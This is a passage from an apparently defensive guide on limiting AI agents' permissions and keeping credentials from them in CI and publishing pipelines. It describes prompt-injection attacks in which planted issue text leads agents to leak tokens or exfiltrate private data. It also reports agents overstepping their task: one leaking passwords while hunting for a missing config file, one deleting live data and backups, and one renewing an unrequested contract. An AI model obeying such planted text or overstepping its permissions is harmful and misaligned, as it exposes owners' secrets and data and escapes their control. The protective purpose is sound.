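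The second step makes the others possible. "Help with issues" is too vague to turn into permissions, but "label new issues" is easy. Microsoft recommends roles that match "the smallest meaningful units of work", with separate roles for reading and writing if a job involves both. For an agent that helps run a small open-source project, the list might look like this:

| Task | May read | May write | Permission ends |
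|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise open issues every morning | Issues in one repository | One summary for the maintainer | When the job finishes |
| Label new issues | The new issue and the existing labels | Labels on that issue | When the job finishes |
| Draft release notes | Changes accepted since the last release | One draft file | When the release goes out |

None of these tasks involves merging code, deleting anything or changing settings, so the owner denies those permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests also recording the most serious effect an agent can complete before somebody else has to make a decision. For the second task, that effect is a wrong label. If it were a new release for any of the tasks, the owner would have granted too much.

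On GitHub, each task should run as a separate job, because GitHub sets the permissions of its automatic token for a whole workflow or job. *Granite* (2025) describes an example job in which one step needs to write to pull requests. A third-party component in the same job also gets that permission, though it doesn't need it. Attackers took over that component in March 2025.

Projects have been slow to grant permissions this carefully. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) found that 99.8% of 447,000 workflows were over-privileged, a figure that Parkinson and colleagues quote. Practice has improved a little since then. *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Huang and Lin) compared 18,938 workflows in December 2022 and September 2024, and found that the share declaring no permissions fell from 84.7% to 74.9%.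 Those workflows receive the repository's default permissions, which may include write access. Only 9.5% of all the workflows set permissions separately for each job.

### An account of its own

The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it log in using a staff member's account. It can then do whatever that person can, which for a WordPress editor includes publishing anyone's posts. The logs record its actions as the editor's, and blocking the agent may also lock the editor out.

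Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named person responsible for approvals and incidents. The six agencies also want a registry of authorised agents, and systems that refuse any agent or key not listed in it. On WordPress, an owner can give the agent its own account with the Contributor role, which cannot publish. On GitHub, the owner can set up a GitHub App, an integration that acts under its own name. Parkinson and colleagues note that an App can grant tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions.

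A separate identity also lets software treat agents differently from people. Entra, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and permissions, does not allow agent identities to hold many of its most powerful roles, even with an administrator's approval. An agent using an administrator's account would escape that limit.

### How much the guidance would allow

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping or simplifying the task may be safer. Microsoft's guidance does not limit agents to low-risk tasks. It allows them to repair the problems they find, but requires an extra approval for deletions, exports and privilege changes.

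In a release pipeline, the agencies' rule would keep agents from uploading a package that thousands of computers install automatically, because that is not a low-risk task. Under Microsoft's guidance, an agent could receive upload rights for a few minutes once somebody had approved the request.

The agencies' detailed advice is less strict than their main rule. In the same document, they call for human approval of high-impact actions and for credentials issued just in time for privileged ones, neither of which would be needed if agents did only low-risk work. The agencies probably expect agents' work to grow, since they recommend starting with low-risk tasks and extending access in phases. Microsoft sells services that carry out much of what it recommends, and it gains when customers give agents more to do.

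For publishing, the agencies' rule is the better place to start, and it limits the agent less than it seems to. Publishing a news story carries real risk, but checking the draft against a stylebook does not. An owner who has split the job into tasks can let the agent check drafts without giving it the right to publish.

### Two tools or forty

A maintainer might ask a coding assistant to summarise one repository's open issues. The assistant reaches GitHub through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the standard Model Context Protocol. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, this task needs two read-only tools on one repository. But if the maintainer connects with a classic personal access token, GitHub's older and broader kind, with the "repo" scope, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. It can use all of them in every repository the maintainer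 can reach. For someone with 50 repositories, that could mean 2,000 combinations of tool and repository instead of the two the task needs, and 800 of them could change something.

In May 2025, security researchers reported an attack that relied on an agent having more access than it needed. An instruction planted in a public repository led the agent to read its user's private repositories and publish the contents. A fine-grained token restricted to reading a single repository would have prevented it.

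GitHub (2026) changed which tools its server displays in January, but this does not solve the problem. With a classic token, the server hides tools the token has no permission to use, so a broad token hides very little. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub rejects calls the token does not cover. An agent with read-only access therefore still sees tools for writing. It cannot use them, but a rejected call may lead it to try another route, much as temporary errors did in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

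The owner should limit the token's permissions and enable only the groups of tools that the task requires. Limiting the token's permissions matters more because it reduces the damage even if the agent finds a way around the tool restrictions or someone steals the token. For its Agentic Workflows, GitHub describes a fine-grained token for additional read access and handles write permission separately.

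### Permissions that are dangerous together

Permissions that look harmless individually can allow too much together. Microsoft describes an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. The agent can collect information in one system and act on it in another, even though nobody approved that combination of access.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for such combinations. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

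- it processes input from untrustworthy sources;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

A session ends when the agent restarts without any of the text it has read. If a job needs all three properties, it needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Each of the three properties allows one step of an attack. The attacker has to get a planted instruction in, use it to reach something valuable, and then send that out or do damage with it, so removing any one property stops the attack.

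An agent that helps a reporter draft an investigative article might search the web, read the reporter's confidential notes and save a draft. Web pages are untrusted and the notes are private, so the agent already has two of the properties. Saving a draft also changes something, but if an editor reads every draft before it goes any further, the arrangement resembles one that Meta accepts, in which a person checks a message before the agent sends it.

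The web search is more dangerous. To open a page, the agent sends the page's address to someone else's server, and an address can carry text. A planted instruction could get the agent to request an address that contains the name of a confidential source. The agent therefore has all three properties even though it has no tool for sending messages.

The newsroom could let the agent browse first and open the notes afterwards, as long as its outside connection closes before the notes open and stays closed. Meta allows this one-way switch within a session. A planted instruction may still be in the agent's context, but the agent could then put a source's name only in the draft, where the editor might catch it. Alternatively, the agent could open only addresses returned by a trusted search service, never ones it composes itself, a restriction Meta suggests for a travel assistant.

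Meta does not present the rule as complete, and the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or misinformation in their output. It also depends on someone recognizing what is sensitive. An owner could have overlooked the shared cache and approved Cline's issue-sorting agent because it seemed to have no access to anything sensitive.

### When a task outgrows its permissions

A fixed list of permissions may not fit when the task changes. The maintainer who wanted a summary may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which involves changing code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that clearing the agent's context and working out new permissions would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the agent keeps its context, the owner is granting new permissions to an agent that may already have read a planted instruction.

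A pipeline's owner can often foresee the second task and make it a separate job with its own permissions. Where that is impractical, owners usually use temporary elevation, in which an agent that normally has very few permissions receives an extra one for a particular piece of work and loses it automatically afterwards. Microsoft advises keeping the same agent identity throughout and putting the time limit on the role, token or approval. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* describes one way to do this, using bundles of permissions that each have an approval process and an expiry date.

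Microsoft warns that temporary access tends to become permanent if it does not expire automatically. OpenAI notes that another service may still hold a valid token after the task has stopped, so the owner has to make sure the token expires too.

An agent should not expand its own job. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that pays approved invoices notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. OpenAI advises pausing the task and getting a decision. The six agencies would also bar agents from changing their own privileges.

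Someone then has to judge the agent's request, and people approve most of what agents ask for. An ordinary approval prompt also rarely reflects how much access the agent already has or how often it has asked.

### A price on extra authority

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, a scheme in which every extra permission has a price that depends on both of those things. The idea of pricing access predates AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, suggested that intelligence agencies use tokens to measure the risk of access to secret documents, with riskier access costing more tokens.

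Under the new scheme, an agent starts with a small set of free permissions. Its owner limits what it may request, and the organisation's security staff list the operations and combinations of operations that no agent may be granted. A trusted component outside the model issues the permissions and keeps the accounts.

Each extra permission has a weight: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. The issuer adds up the weights and multiplies the total by

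1 / (1 − share of a forbidden combination held)

The share includes whatever the new permission would add. If the forbidden combination is the one in the Rule of Two, an agent with one of the three properties has a share of one third and a multiplier of 1.5. With two properties, the multiplier is 3. With all three, it would be infinite, so the issuer refuses the request regardless of the agent's budget.

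The result is a per-minute charge against a budget that refills over time. Each request temporarily raises the charge for later ones. Permissions also expire, in the proposal's example after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

In that example, an agent can read public issues without using any units, but doing so already counts as taking in untrusted input. The agent then has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes and then holds both permissions for another six uses 93 units, including a small amount added for the second request. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units.

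The proposal also describes an attack on an agent. A planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it, and the agent begins requesting access to one private repository a minute. By the eighth, the charge has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the agent cannot cover the charge for a ninth. When it tries to open a public pull request, the issuer refuses because that would complete the forbidden combination. The agent later loses access to all eight repositories, but another attempt still fails because the session counts as one that has handled private data.

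In this example, the ceiling stopped the leak, while the price only limited how much private code the agent could read and for how long. An owner could therefore adopt just the ceiling and keep the more valuable half of the scheme. The ceiling is stricter than Meta's rule because a property, once acquired, counts for the whole session. After browsing the web, the reporter's agent could not open the confidential notes, even when its connection had closed.

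Nobody has tested the full scheme. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate it, ran only a short simulation, and describe its performance in practice as an open question. Their experiment with tool labels provides some evidence on showing agents a cost, since the labels included one from 1 to 10. With labels alone, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 19.1% of tasks, down from 38.4%, but the share of tasks it completed without a powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%.

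Even a working version would have gaps. The issuer can count only the authority it has issued, so it would miss a tool that keeps its own token. The budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but an agent can leak a secret in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. Uploading a package to a public registry is one such action.

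### Revising the list

Temporary elevation produces a record of the permissions an agent has needed, which the owner can use to correct the original list. In the elastic scheme, an audit suggests adding a permission to the baseline if the agent has requested it in enough of its recent tasks, and removing any that the agent has stopped using. The owner decides, because a permission that the agent often needs may still be unsafe for it to hold all the time.

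Teams usually expand these lists with much less thought. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad reading role because it is quick to set up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team adds write access, grants more than it meant to, and moves on. Microsoft recommends requiring a new approval whenever a workflow changes materially and reviewing all of the agent's permissions together.

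An agent can also gain powers without any action by its owner. OpenAI warns that a connector, the software that links an agent to an outside service, may be read-only today but add a tool for writing in its next update. The agent can use the new tool at once if the owner has permitted everything the connector offers, but if they have permitted only particular tools by name, it stays off until somebody reviews it.

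## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

After limiting a token to the permissions one task needs, its owner still has to decide where to keep it. If an agent can read the environment variable or file that holds the token, copies tend to end up in other places, most of which are designed to store and share text.

### Where a readable credential goes

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides the exposure of a secret into five stages. First, the secret enters the agent's surroundings, perhaps because someone pasted it into a prompt or left it in a file. Second, the software around the model copies it into conversation history, logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages. Third, a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake leads the agent to reveal or misuse it. Fourth, somebody uses it to act on a service.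 Fifth, it keeps working outside the original session until it expires or its owner revokes it. The copying happens even without an attacker, and it is hard to undo because nobody keeps a list of the copies.

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how an agent can leak credentials during routine work. An agent connecting a program to an outside service opens the project's .env file, where developers keep such settings, to look up the key's name. The file also contains the key itself, so the key becomes part of the text the model works from. The agent may then write it into a configuration file, a test or a code change, because nothing distinguishes it from a placeholder. Docker cites the security company GitGuardian, which counted about 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025 and found that AI-assisted code leaked them at roughly twice the general rate. Agents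 may not account for the whole difference, since people who use them may also write more programs that need keys.

Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It then read the computer's variables and entire configuration files, did this across ten sessions, and leaked live production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. Udinmwen adds that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, so a reprimand in the first session would probably not have prevented the same behavior in the other nine.

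The program that runs the agent can also save a secret without the model doing anything unusual. When a user tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, not to ask again about a command, it records the command in a settings file inside the project, along with any password the command contains. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed in 1,994 public repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives the locations of 2,282 of them, with 1,122 in local settings files and 1,160 in shared settings, saved chat transcripts and the repositories' histories. A repository's history preserves old versions of every file, so deleting the settings file does not remove the password.

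Even security specialists can make this mistake. On the blog ironPeak, one describes publishing such a file, with database passwords and API keys in it, to a repository and noticing only afterwards.

Some project owners put credentials in the agent's instruction file, which tells the agent how to work on the project. Radware's *The New .env* reports finding credentials there for databases, payment services and AI models. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, it appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, so a team that searched only its setup guides would have missed it.

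A secret in a prompt usually leaves the owner's control, because the model runs on a provider's computers. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing decoy web addresses and credentials. According to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, third parties opened the addresses and used the decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Dragos reports evidence of break-ins at providers and of unauthorised access to prompts by companies that supply models through online marketplaces. These results show that some services leak prompts, but they are of little help in estimating how likely a particular service is to do so.

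An agent in a publishing pipeline can also leak a secret in the text it was asked to produce. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that agents able to publish externally disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks. The security company Cyberhaven ran the test on five models and sells protection against such leaks, and the test concerned company information in general rather than credentials. Still, an agent that publishes a confidential plan by mistake is unlikely to be reliably better at protecting a password.

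### Coding agents that leaked tokens on GitHub

In late 2025 the security company Aikido described a weakness in workflows that used coding agents from several developers. Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd* that the workflows gave agents privileged tokens and tools while also feeding them text from issues, pull requests or descriptions of code changes. Aikido found this pattern in at least five Fortune 500 companies.

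One example was Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. An agent sorted incoming issues there, and Google let it run only four commands: one to print text and three to view, edit and comment on issues. This was much more restrictive than the shell that Cline gave its agent, but the agent could also read a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could write to issues and pull requests. In a private copy with test credentials, Aikido's researchers planted text in an issue that led the agent to write its keys into the same issue, where anyone could have read them had it been the real repository.

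Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report. Restricting the agent to a short list of commands had not been enough, because the agent could read secrets and use one of those commands to publish them. Without access to secrets, the same planted text could only have caused the agent to deface an issue.

By default, the GitHub integrations for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ran only when someone with write access to the repository started the workflow. Owners who wanted the agent to answer strangers had to switch off this main protection. With Claude Code, Daelman writes, doing so almost always made it possible to extract a privileged GitHub token. This was true even if the agent looked up the issue itself instead of the workflow pasting it into the agent's instructions. Codex had a second safeguard that an owner would also have had to weaken. Cline opened its issue-sorting agent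 to every GitHub user within weeks of Aikido's disclosure.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, saw the same problem in a wider range of agents. Its *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists tokens in repositories, .env files, command histories and environment variables. Some of these agents could not connect to outside addresses, so the testers gave them legitimate-looking tasks that kept failing, then led them to "discover" that the errors had to do with credentials. The agents then displayed the secrets in the chat.

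Like GitHub, NVIDIA accepts environment variables as a place for secrets only where no agent can run commands.

### Four places to keep a credential

An owner has four choices, and should move down the table only when the task rules out the one above.

| Arrangement | What an intruder could take from the agent's machine | What the intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | Nothing | Spoil the agent's output |
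| A broker adds the credential elsewhere | Nothing, but the broker will accept requests | Make any request the broker allows until the job ends |
| A short-lived token for one resource | The token | Use that resource from any computer until the token expires |
| A stored key | The key | Use everything the key covers until somebody revokes it |

Many agents don't need a credential if another step fetches their material. For release notes, for instance, a conventional script with read access can collect the accepted changes into a file. The agent then runs in a separate job that receives the file but not the script's token, and it writes its draft to a second file for a later step to save. A newsroom can also export an article for a style check instead of connecting the agent to the content management system.

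This works when the owner knows in advance what the agent has to read. It is less practical for an agent that investigates failed builds, because each log it opens may lead to another. Even the agent that drafts release notes needs one credential, the key to access its model.

### One request through a broker

A credential broker is a trusted component that adds a credential to an approved request, so the agent never sees that credential. GitHub's Agentic Workflows use one broker for the model and another for tools. Each runs in its own container, an environment isolated from others on the same machine.

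Suppose someone opens an issue and a workflow starts an agent to label it. The owner has given GitHub a key for the model and a token that can read the repository. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture* and its earlier account of the design, a request then travels as follows:

1. The agent sends its instructions and the text of the issue to an API proxy in another container. The request contains no key.
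2. The proxy adds the model key and forwards the request to the company that runs the model. The model's reply asks for a tool, say one that lists the repository's labels.
3. The agent sends this tool call to a gateway, which makes available only the tools that the owner has listed.
4. The gateway passes the call to a GitHub MCP server in a further container. This server has the GitHub token and makes the request.
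5. The list of labels returns to the agent without the token, and the agent chooses one.

The token in this design is read-only, so a separate job with write permission must apply the label after the agent finishes. The MCP servers receive their secrets in environment variables. By NVIDIA's reasoning, this is acceptable because the agent cannot run commands in the servers' containers.

If the issue contains a planted instruction to print every environment variable, an agent that obeys will print neither the model key nor the GitHub token. The agent can still misuse the connections it has. GitHub cautions that the proxy does not check which program in the agent's container is calling it. An intruder's program there could therefore use the model at the owner's expense while the job ran, but could not take the key and use it later.

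The gateway can also remove material before the agent reads it. In public repositories, it by default hides anything written by people outside the project. An owner who wants an agent to label issues from outsiders has to relax this filter, which makes it more important that the agent has nothing worth stealing.

Coding agents need compilers and other programs from the machine they run on, so it is difficult to hide every file from them. GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the machine's files and places empty directories over selected parts. A key left in an unexpected place might remain visible, so the owner still has to know where the secrets are.

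As a further precaution, GitHub searches the workflow's files for its secrets before uploading any logs, and replaces all but the first three characters of each one it finds. Because the search looks for exact matches, it would catch a token that a tool had printed in an error message, but would probably miss one that an agent had encoded or split in two.

### What a vault can and cannot do

Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic, tested the company's commercial broker, Corvic Security Vault, in September 2026. The vault keeps each credential in a connector, a record that links the credential to one service's address. The agent's code names a connector, and the vault adds the credential only to requests for that address.

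The researchers wrote down the expected results of 16 checks, then ran them from inside the agent's sandbox. The sandbox had two connectors, one to GitHub and one to FRED, a database of economic statistics. In one check, code in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub without having the token. This check was essential because a sandbox with no working connection would also have leaked nothing.

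In the other checks, the researchers looked for ways to get at the credential. They searched 20 environment variables and 12 files where programs commonly keep secrets, and found none. They sent requests to three echo services, websites that repeat whatever they receive, and no token came back. A request to OpenAI failed for lack of authentication while the GitHub connector was attached, so the vault had not sent GitHub's token to OpenAI. Two addresses where cloud machines can often obtain credentials did not respond.

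All 16 checks met their expected security outcome, but the FRED connector did not work. The vault was set up to send the key in a request header, but FRED requires it in the web address. FRED rejected the request, and nothing leaked. This failure is safer for a pipeline than it may seem, because an agent that searched for other tokens, as one of Anthropic's did after an authentication error, would have found nothing.

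Sixteen checks chosen by the manufacturer cannot establish how often the vault would fail. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, in which one address sends a program on to another, or what happens if an attacker takes over the service at the approved address. They also did not try to manipulate an agent with planted instructions. The results show only that ordinary searches from inside this sandbox did not reveal the credential.

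The more important limitation, which applies to every broker, is that hiding a key does not reduce what the key permits. Kenney and colleagues write that "a valid token with write authority remains a valid token with write authority". They scored eight threats from 1 to 25 before and after adding the vault. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, but the difference between the two reductions makes sense.

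Hiding a credential from an agent doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do with it. NHI Mgmt Group's *AI agent identity risk is really a machine identity problem* describes a coding agent that found a token for the hosting service Railway in the code of the software company PocketOS. The token had far more permissions than it needed, and the agent used it to delete the live data and the backups in nine seconds. A broker would have kept the agent from finding the token. But if the broker had forwarded every request using the same token, the agent could have deleted the same data without seeing the token.

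A broker can also limit what the agent does with the hidden key if the broker's owner adds rules. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the address, type of operation and content of each request outside the model, and requiring a person's approval for deletions and external publication. With such rules, a broker could have let PocketOS's agent read the database but refused the deletion. Reducing the token's own permissions is still preferable where the service allows it.

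### When the broker is the target

Putting many credentials behind one broker also lets an attacker find them all in one place. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that passes requests to more than 100 model services. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the PyTorch Korea forum, explains that the gateway stores the keys for those services in its database, so an intruder who takes over one server may get them all.

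Many of these gateways are poorly protected. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports on a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations that anyone on the internet could reach. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Wiz, the cloud security company that ran the scan, also found a flaw that let a logged-in user run code on the server with full control.

A broker can also leak credentials through its own logs. LiteLLM (2026) disclosed in March that some of its custom guardrails, which check requests and responses, caused the gateway to record complete requests, which could include the headers containing programs' keys. Administrators could see the keys in spending logs, and anyone with access to the separate systems that collected the gateway's performance records could see them there.

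It is still better to keep keys in a broker than to leave them with the agent, because a broker runs fixed code and its owner can restrict who connects to it, whereas an agent has to read whatever strangers send. But a small team may be safer using the broker built into its pipeline than running its own gateway that nobody has time to update. The team should also keep publishing credentials out of any broker that agents use.

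### Short-lived tokens and trusted publishing

Some tools only work if they hold a token themselves. For these cases, NVIDIA advises issuing a short-lived token with narrow permissions and revoking it as soon as the task is complete. Expiry doesn't prevent immediate misuse, as the nine-second incident at PocketOS shows, but it does stop a thief from using the token later. If the suspicious failures at Cline do mark the theft of its npm token, the intruder waited about two weeks before publishing with it, and a one-hour token would have expired by then.

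Trusted publishing applies this idea to package registries. PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, introduced it in 2023, and npm followed in 2025. Trusted publishing relies on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm the identity of a person or program to another service.

A maintainer first tells PyPI which repository and workflow file may publish a package. When the release job runs, it asks GitHub for a signed statement naming its repository and workflow. The job presents this statement to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with those the maintainer registered. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token that lasts 15 minutes and works only for the packages linked to that workflow. The maintainer no longer has to store a publishing token, so there is none for an agent to find.

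On GitHub, a job can request an identity statement only if its configuration grants that permission. In a pipeline that also contains agents, the owner should grant it only to the publishing job. The agent should run from a different workflow file, because the registry identifies the publisher by file and may not distinguish between two jobs in the same one. Adopting trusted publishing does not cancel older tokens, as Cline learned, so the owner should also revoke them and turn on npm's setting that refuses them.

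Trusted publishing verifies which workflow is requesting permission to publish, but not whether that workflow still does what its owner intended. If Cline's nightly release job had used it, the intruder could not have stolen a long-lived token, but code planted through the cache could have requested a temporary one and published immediately.

### The LiteLLM key

LiteLLM, which makes the gateway, suffered two attacks on its releases in 2026. In March, according to the post on the PyTorch Korea forum, attackers used a stolen token to upload malicious versions to PyPI. LiteLLM then moved its release process to a separate repository and appears to have adopted trusted publishing. In October, an attacker got past these measures without stealing a PyPI token.

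*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM accidentally published on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running agents. LiteLLM quickly removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that on 10 October an intruder used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token. The platform had the token so that agents could open pull requests, but nobody had limited it to that job. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. The intruder then ran workflows that captured the tokens of two engineers, and deleted the records a few minutes later.

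On 21 October the intruder overrode the protections on the code and pointed the release pipeline at a repository with a nearly identical name. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The intruder started one with the first engineer's token and approved it with the second's.

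LiteLLM's own pipeline therefore built, signed and published the malicious version. An outside researcher reported it 27 minutes after it reached PyPI, and the registry quarantined it after an hour and 44 minutes. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying AWS credentials the package had stolen from users.

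Revoking the master key in May would have stopped this attack. Failing to revoke it would have done much less damage if the GitHub token had been limited, because the intruder could have done little more than open pull requests, which maintainers could reject. This is true whether or not LiteLLM's agents could read the token themselves, because the platform had more permissions than any of their tasks required, and the leaked key gave the intruder all of them.

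In November LiteLLM stopped signing its releases with a stored key and began using the workflow's identity instead, which leaves one less key to steal. The change would not have exposed the October release as malicious, because either kind of signature shows only which pipeline produced a package, not whether someone has taken over that pipeline.

### Stored keys on WordPress sites

For some services, a stored key is the best option available to outside programs. On a self-hosted WordPress site, this is usually an application password, a feature WordPress has offered since version 5.6 in 2020. A user creates one on their profile page and gives it a name, such as "style checker". WordPress displays the 24-character password once, and the program sends it with the username in each request. The application password does not work on the normal login page, and the user can revoke it without affecting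 other programs or changing their own password.

These properties make an application password much safer to give an agent than someone's real password. But it doesn't expire by default, and it carries all the permissions of the account that created it, even if it is named "drafts only".

The owner should generate the application password from the agent's own Contributor account and, if possible, store it in a broker that accepts only requests to read posts and save drafts. The broker keeps the password out of the agent's logs and drafts, and the Contributor role stops the agent from publishing even if the broker's rules contain a mistake.

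Contributors cannot normally upload images. Promoting the agent to Author would let it upload them, but would also let it publish. Instead, an editor can add the images while reviewing the draft, or a separate script with its own account can upload them from a folder.

If the team cannot run a broker and has to keep the password where the agent works, the Contributor account becomes the main protection. An intruder who copied the password could fill the site with bad drafts from any computer until someone revoked the password, but could not publish them.

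## Refusing or confining code execution

An owner trying to hide every credential may miss one, and an agent with a command line can find it. The simplest protection for an agent that writes or edits text is to give it no command line. It has to read an article, perhaps look something up, and save the result, and a small prewritten program can do each of these. An agent that repairs software is harder to restrict because it has to build the program and run the tests to tell whether a repair works. It therefore needs a sandbox, and the owner has to decide how strong to make it.

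### "Run this command" and "save this text"

A command line interprets a string of text as a program. An agent could save a draft by running a command that writes it to a file, but the same line could contain a second command that does something else. Part of the draft may also run as a command if the draft contains characters that have a special meaning on the command line.

A fixed operation called "save draft" takes a draft's number and some text, and stores the text as text, so a planted command can at worst end up as a sentence in the draft. The inputs are typed, which means that the program expects a certain kind of value for each one, such as a whole number or a text of limited length, and rejects anything else. An agent that maintains help pages might need only three operations:

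| Operation | Inputs | What the program refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Save draft | A draft's number and its new text | Published pages, other people's drafts, scripts in the text |
| Fetch page | A web address | Sites not on the owner's list, addresses inside the organisation's network |
| Check link | The number of a link in the page | Links that were not there when the job began |

Without the last restriction, the agent could leak a confidential name by putting it in the address of a new link, just as the reporter's agent could by browsing. The operation should also return only whether the linked page exists, so that no text from that page reaches the model.

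These operations are only as safe as the code behind them. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the code that turns a model's output into actions. They collected 446 published advisories about flaws in the source code of OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline release installed. A typical mistake is to accept a file name that points outside the permitted folder, which would let "save draft" overwrite a build script. A sandbox around the command line does not prevent this if the code that handles file names runs outside the sandbox.

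Automated scanners miss many of these flaws. The standard rules of two widely used scanners detected 21.7% and 13.8% of the 217 advisories that Zhang and colleagues had set aside for testing. Rules written specially for agents detected 66.8% and 75.1%, but they produced so many doubtful alerts on live code that people would have to review them. An owner is therefore safer with a few short operations that a colleague can read in an afternoon than with a large general-purpose agent with its dangerous features switched off.

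The drawback is that somebody has to write a new operation whenever the work changes, and until then the agent can only stop and report what it could not do. Adding a "run script" operation for such cases would give the agent command-line access again.

### When a right to write becomes a right to run

An agent without a command line can still cause code to run if another program executes files the agent writes, and software projects contain many such files. A JavaScript project, for instance, lists the packages it depends on, and a package can include a script that runs during installation, as the altered Cline release did. By adding one line to the list, an agent could run a stranger's program on the next machine that installs the project. npm can ignore installation scripts, though some packages don't work without them.

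A build configuration lists the commands that turn source code into a finished program, so whoever can edit it chooses what the build machine runs. A workflow file is more dangerous because whoever edits it can also request permissions and secrets for its commands. GitHub requires the Apps that agents use to have a separate permission to change workflow files, and an agent that edits documentation does not need it.

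Content systems have the same problem in less obvious places, such as web pages, which can carry scripts that run in the browser of anyone who opens them. WordPress calls permission to save such scripts "unfiltered HTML". On an ordinary single site, Administrators and Editors have it, and WordPress strips scripts from what Authors and Contributors save. On a network of sites, only the network's top administrators have this permission.

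Promoting a WordPress agent from Contributor to Editor, perhaps so that it can correct other people's posts, also lets it post unfiltered HTML, including scripts that run in readers' browsers. If a logged-in administrator previews an unpublished draft containing such a script, the script may be able to act with the administrator's rights, which normally include installing plugins that run on the server. A site that gives an agent the Editor role should use the WordPress configuration setting that removes everyone's permission to post unfiltered HTML.

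GitHub Pages, a service that publishes websites from repositories, builds them with Jekyll, a generator that turns folders of text files into websites. Jekyll's plugins are programs that run during the build, so GitHub Pages accepts only those on its list. An owner who wants another plugin can build the site in a GitHub Actions workflow instead. The list does not apply there, so anyone who can add a plugin file to the repository can run code in that workflow.

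Hugo, another generator, has security settings in its configuration that by default let a build start only a few named outside programs and let templates read few environment variables other than those whose names begin with HUGO_. Hugo also ignores template code placed directly in an article unless the owner enables it. These defaults suit an agent that writes articles, but the configuration usually sits in the same repository as the articles, so an agent that can edit the whole repository can relax them. The owner should limit the agent to the articles folder and have the pipeline reject any change it makes outside that folder.

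GitHub's documentation offers a weaker form of this check as an example of extra instructions for the AI that reviews an agent's output. The reviewing AI is told to look for changes to workflow files and to the scripts in a JavaScript project's configuration. A fixed rule that compares file names with a list is more reliable because planted text cannot change its result.

A dataset can run code on the machine that processes it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intrusion in July began with a malicious dataset that could do this because of two features of the company's processing pipeline. The intruder needed only to submit data, which the site invites people to do.

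### How a pipeline amplifies a small permission

A well-sandboxed agent may still be allowed to start workflows outside its sandbox. These workflows run on machines with production credentials and permission to deploy, so the agent can use them to do things it couldn't do from its own machine. Goel calls this privilege amplification. In one of his scenarios, an agent reads a pull request, follows malicious instructions in the code comments and starts a workflow that deploys to production without the usual approval.

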